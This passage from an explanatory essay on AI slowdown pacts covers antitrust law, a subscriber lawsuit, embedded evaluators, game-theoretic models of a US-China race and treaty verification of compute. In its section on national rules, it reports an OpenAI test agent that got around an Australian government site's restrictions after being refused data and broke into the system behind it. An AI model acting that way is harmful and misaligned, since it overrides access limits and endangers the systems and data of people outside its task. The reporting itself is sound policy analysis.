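The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the others stop working on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The companies could do this voluntarily, sign a formal agreement, or each make a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

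Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests a safer alternative, in which companies invest jointly in safety research but each sets its own timetable. The table compares these options with a law that requires a pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What it does about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
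| Joint safety research with separate timetables | Lower than for a joint slowdown | No direct limit |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test also delays its rivals |
| Formal agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Limits every company that signs |
| A law that requires a pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Limits every company the law covers |

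The features that make an agreement trustworthy also make it easier to attack in court. Rivals would want written terms, notice of every pause, inspections and some consequence for cheating, and Felstead points out that these would help to prove that the companies had agreed to hold back their products. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so a company that kept to an illegal pause couldn't sue a rival that broke it.

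Existing antitrust exceptions offer limited help. Holland & Knight mentions the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Companies that notify the government of a venture also face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. But the act was written for research that companies do together, so it is a poor fit for a promise to do less research.

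### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay. He wanted the US government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

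Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that Amodei's essay was an offer to slow down together and that his rivals accepted it with their approving replies. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

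According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, subscribers suing the companies argue that they will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. Suppose a court found that the slowdown reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month each. The subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $720 million because antitrust law triples damages. The subscribers also want an injunction, which could matter more to the companies than the money because it could stop them from coordinating their pace.

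The case has weak points. The subscribers concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product, and they have no internal documents. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", expresses an opinion without promising anything, and Altman firmly committed only to admitting evaluators. But the subscribers also allege that company representatives have met regularly since July. Those meetings could be better evidence of an agreement, depending on what the companies discussed.

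SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to arbitration. The subscribers opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and the judge refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court has not yet decided whether the companies agreed to anything, and the first case conference is due on 23 December.

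The accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The White House's support wouldn't necessarily protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices high, and held that they weren't immune just because federal officials had known of the scheme and tolerated it. The companies could still defend meetings about how to test models more easily than meetings about when to release them.

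Amodei's waiver would offer firmer protection if Congress granted it. But lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

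The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already reviewing their approach to collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a joint pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned automatically. Companies could use the guidelines to see what federal officials are likely to challenge, but guidelines don't bind courts or private plaintiffs, so they would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

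The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation, according to ETV Bharat. A law that made every developer stop at a dangerous capability would therefore avoid most of the dispute. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What rivals would need to check

A pact faces other obstacles besides the law. According to Felstead, Anthropic had said by June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

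Companies can enforce a promise by checking on each other instead of going to court, if cheating has later consequences. In the earlier example of two rivals that pay for all the harm they cause, each earned $85 million when both bought the $20 million safety measure. Suppose they promise to buy it for every new model. A company that secretly skips it once earns $150 million, which is $65 million more than if it had kept its promise. But if the rival finds out and both skip the measure from then on, each loses the $85 million it would have earned on every later model. Cheating therefore loses money if they expect to compete over even one more model.

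If the cheating stays hidden for three models, the cheater gains $195 million. The companies would then have to expect at least three more models for the promise to hold. This is roughly why hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The promise also fails near the end of a race, when there may be no later models on which the cheater would lose out. False alarms could end it even if both companies had kept their word.

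How hard a pact is to check depends on what the companies promise. Holland & Knight say a pact might limit the computing power used in training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A very large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves records, so an inspector who can see those records should be able to find it.

The use of AI to improve AI is much harder to measure, because the same coding agent can work on a safety test and then on a more capable model. Suppose a developer promises to use no more than 10% of its computing power to make its models more capable, but uses 15% and records the extra 5% as safety research. It would be doing 50% more capability work than it had promised. An inspector would have to understand the purpose of individual experiments to notice this, and some experiments advance both safety and capability.

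### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

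OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. METR now works inside both companies, so it is the closest thing so far to the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but it cannot make either company pause.

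METR had worked with several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. It stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

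A similar statement could confirm that a company had stayed within an agreed limit on development speed, even with the size and timing of its training runs redacted. This would also be safer under antitrust law than competitors exchanging development plans, although it wouldn't make an illegal limit legal.

The present arrangements could probably confirm that a company has kept a simple promise. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model to January, and METR's staff should be able to see whether it has begun early. That would not show how much Anthropic was improving its existing models in the meantime. To judge overall speed, assessors would need regular access to records of computing power and experiments, not just to a model or a safety team, and they would need to compare the companies using the same definitions.

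OpenAI's terms could also delay rivals' discovery of cheating. If an assessor found a breach in March but agreed to publish in June, a rival that had kept its promise would lose three months. A pact could solve this by letting the assessor warn the other companies immediately, without sharing technical details. But nothing announced so far requires assessors to do this, and neither company has promised its rivals a particular speed that they could check.

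Rivals would also have to trust the assessors. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI might therefore want a second assessor to confirm a finding that Anthropic had kept its word, although these ties don't show that METR favours Anthropic. A second opinion would be easier to get if several organisations worked inside each company.

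Even a well-monitored agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave Google, Meta and SpaceXAI free to catch up. All three have promised under the accord to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but it doesn't require them to show that auditor how much computing power they use in training.

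## Whether states can bind one another

An agreement between American companies or an American law would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. Governments could close that gap with an agreement of their own, but no court or police force could make the United States and China keep it.

### Where national rules stop

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the system behind an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal test. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent got around the site's restrictions when it was refused some of the information. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics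 and internal file names, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told Australia by writing to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in.

Australia can regulate the AI products that companies sell there, but this agent was part of a company's own test. The government could threaten legal consequences afterwards, but it had no way to inspect the test beforehand. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York don't require a developer to tell a foreign government anything.

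Most countries, like Australia, have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. The United States and China, which have most of the developers, hesitate because either could lose ground to the other by pausing alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up.

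### The case that states are trapped

People who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence usually believe that the first state to control it could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) express this view as a set of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, then argue against it. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters to their argument.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
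|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 each | State 0, rival 4 |
| **State races** | State 4, rival 0 | 2 each |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if the rival races). In the earlier example of two companies, each did better by skipping the $20 million safety measure for the same reason. Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Economists call this kind of collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma.

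Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI is harder to control by agreement than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Entering the field costs less, nobody can separate the civilian uses from the military ones, and the same technology could bring both wealth and military power. These are good reasons to expect a treaty to be difficult, but they don't show that a state gains by racing.

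Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan would work only if China accepted falling behind without starting a war and the American government wanted to use its lead for safety.

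### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute two of the payoffs. They lower the value of a race between the two states from 2 to 1. A race leaves less time for safety research, and much of that research is useful only if developers can stop when a test goes badly. A race also makes war more likely, since a state that expects its rival to achieve lasting dominance has a reason to attack first. AI that could locate nuclear submarines would add to the danger by making a first strike look possible.

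They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not dominate anyone. A small lead may not bring military superiority. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, the winning state might lose control of it.

With the new numbers, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

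Their stronger argument is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose a rival is 80% likely to hold back if the state does, but only 20% likely if the state races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.4. The argument holds only if the rival can see what the state is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found the same for companies.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to favour a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses is slower but has no risk of losing control.

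Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so a *W* of 1 means the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states *C*. For two evenly matched states with a *W* of 1, and with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the model's formulas give a state these average payoffs:

| *C* | Both pause | State races, rival pauses | State pauses, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
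|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause. In the bottom row, a state pauses even if its rival doesn't, because joining the race would add to a danger it cares about more than winning.

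The changes happen at two thresholds. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), *B* the advantage gained by cutting corners (1.5 here) and *L* the state's chance of losing an even contest (0.5). Pausing is the better response to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and the better response to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *sW* / (1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

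These thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Two states that put *C* at 1 would then no longer be certain to race, and each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser can therefore change the result even if nobody becomes more afraid of AI.

If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the thresholds would be about 2.9 and 5.2. A state would need a greater fear of catastrophe to join a pause but less fear to pause alone, because in this model a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed.

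A race is harder to stop when one state is ahead. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses once *C* exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state keeps racing until *C* is about 3.6, even if the leader has paused, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The United States and China may be in this position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

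The model may overstate the value of pausing, because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that one of the states still wins the prize. A real moratorium could last for decades. If that cut the value of a joint pause from 0.5 to 0.2 and left the value of racing alone unchanged, *C* would have to be about 4 instead of 1.6 for two equal states to keep to the pause.

A government's choice depends on how bad its leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, and cite scientists' warnings, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and Britain. They also have a stake in this conclusion, since two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

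China may not be racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such a race in China's public statements and actions. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But they warn that American talk of a race could start one.

### What a treaty would have to limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit for the ban is a hundredth of the computing threshold at which California's and New York's safety laws start to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that limit.

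The limits are so low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount. The draft would also restrict some AI research because it could produce such algorithms. This research is much harder to check than a training run, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm with few chips or none.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 500 trillion operations a second, they would take about four years to reach the amount of computation that would be banned, but only about two weeks to reach the amount that would require approval.

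A limit on training may come too late if dangerous models already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, says inspectors would then also have to check what people use existing models for, and even small groups of chips would need monitoring if they could run a dangerous model. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models, so governments may need a treaty that covers the use of existing models as well as training.

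### How inspectors could find a violation

Checking a known data centre is the easier part. Inspectors could visit it, watch it through tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the result matches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections possible now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. It mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency as a common model because the agency combines inspections with records of nuclear material, remote cameras and satellite images.

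Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends trying such methods on American chip exports first, since the experience could help with a later treaty.

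New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

Chips that people already own are the main weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could find more. But satellites reliably detect only data centres with about 10,000 or more H100s, more than 600 times the limit in the draft treaty.

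At the speed assumed above, a hidden facility with 1,000 H100s would exceed the ban's limit in just over three weeks. Satellites might never detect it, so a treaty would depend on whistleblowers, sales records and spies, and smaller sites leave less evidence for all of these. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that monitoring known chips can't reveal research in a secret data centre. Such a treaty could probably stop an openly run project with hundreds of thousands of chips, but it would be much less reliable against a small secret one, and better algorithms will keep making small projects more capable.

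### What could follow a violation

In the first table, a penalty worth more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. As with the fine for companies, the penalty would have to be larger if inspectors missed some violations. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls, with action to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

That last resort could be a cyberattack or a missile. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but warn that it could lead to nuclear war, for example if one state wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model. They also expect the threat to work only for a time, because better algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

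Trade measures are less dangerous and have worked before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bars members from trading those chemicals with non-members. As more countries joined, non-members lost suppliers and customers. A fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

An AI treaty could use chips in the same way. A country that refused to join would get no advanced chips, memory or chipmaking machines, while members could have access to computing power for permitted uses. This would put strong pressure on almost every country except the two that matter most: the United States, which dominates chip design, and China, which is trying to build its own supply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was developing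 its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The ozone problem was also easier to solve. Manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job, whereas a state that gives up superintelligence has no substitute for the power it hoped to gain. American officials calculated in the 1980s that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country followed, which corresponds to the bottom row of Roussel and colleagues' model. Countries could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was again releasing a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

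### Paying victims in other countries

Nuclear power offers a precedent for compensation. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident and must have insurance or other funds to cover its liability. Victims in other member countries can claim too, usually in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and the other members must recognise the judgment. A 1997 convention adds an international fund. Countries contribute mainly according to their nuclear capacity, and half the money is reserved for victims outside the country of the accident.

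Under a similar treaty for AI, a hospital in Kenya could claim compensation from an American developer without proving negligence. A charge of $1,000 per chip, about 3% of the 2025 price of an H100, would raise around $20 billion from the 20.2 million frontier chips. If half were set aside for foreign victims, it would cover the $10 billion accident in the earlier example.

But a compensation treaty helps only if the country that causes the harm has joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to foreign farmers whose land was contaminated. Some governments compensated their own farmers. The sums are also small. The 1997 convention requires a country to provide roughly $400 million before the fund contributes, less than a ten-thousandth of the $5 trillion disaster considered earlier.

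Tracing the harm would also be harder. A reactor has a known owner and a fixed location, and investigators can trace fallout back to it, but the Kenyan hospital might never learn which model an attacker had used. A compensation treaty would therefore need to require developers to keep records and report incidents. Australia's 84-day wait shows why those reports should go to the affected country.

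### Where governments stand

After a summit in September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

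In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement does not address how quickly companies develop AI, and Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

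Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with a treaty but doesn't commit China to one. In November Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also that "we have to be careful".

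Britain wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami this month.

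The four aims include no penalty and no limit on computing power or speed. If every country adopted them, they would help most with harm that crosses borders, because Australia could expect a prompt report. They would do less about the race. Leaders are due to sign the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said the world can't wait that long to act, The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

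Britain would need American and Chinese support. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis, quotes an unnamed senior figure who suggests starting with a "coalition of the willing". Its members could share test results and set conditions for selling AI in their markets, but few of the developers they wanted to restrain would be based in their countries. Britain's expertise also depends on American goodwill. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

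On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Even if he is right, common containment standards could prevent such failures, so his objection is a stronger argument against a moratorium than against this proposal.

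### What other countries would get

An executive council would govern the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join the council later. A small council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops, but it would leave most of the people at risk without a vote. Their countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining the treaty.

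The G20 is broader and represents Kenya through the African Union, but it still leaves out many countries, including Chile. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres wants all UN members to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Not all countries without frontier developers want AI development to slow. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States did not attend, South Africa, Brazil and India pressed for fair data rules and digital infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In their declaration, the leaders also called for helping countries on the margins of the digital economy. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would have to offer these countries a share of the existing technology,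 much as the ozone fund paid for new equipment.

Neither Britain's four aims nor CNA's account of the scientists' proposal mentions compensation. For now, someone in Chile harmed by an American model would have to sue the developer under American law or turn to Chile's courts, and the developer could ignore a Chilean judgment if it had no assets in Chile.
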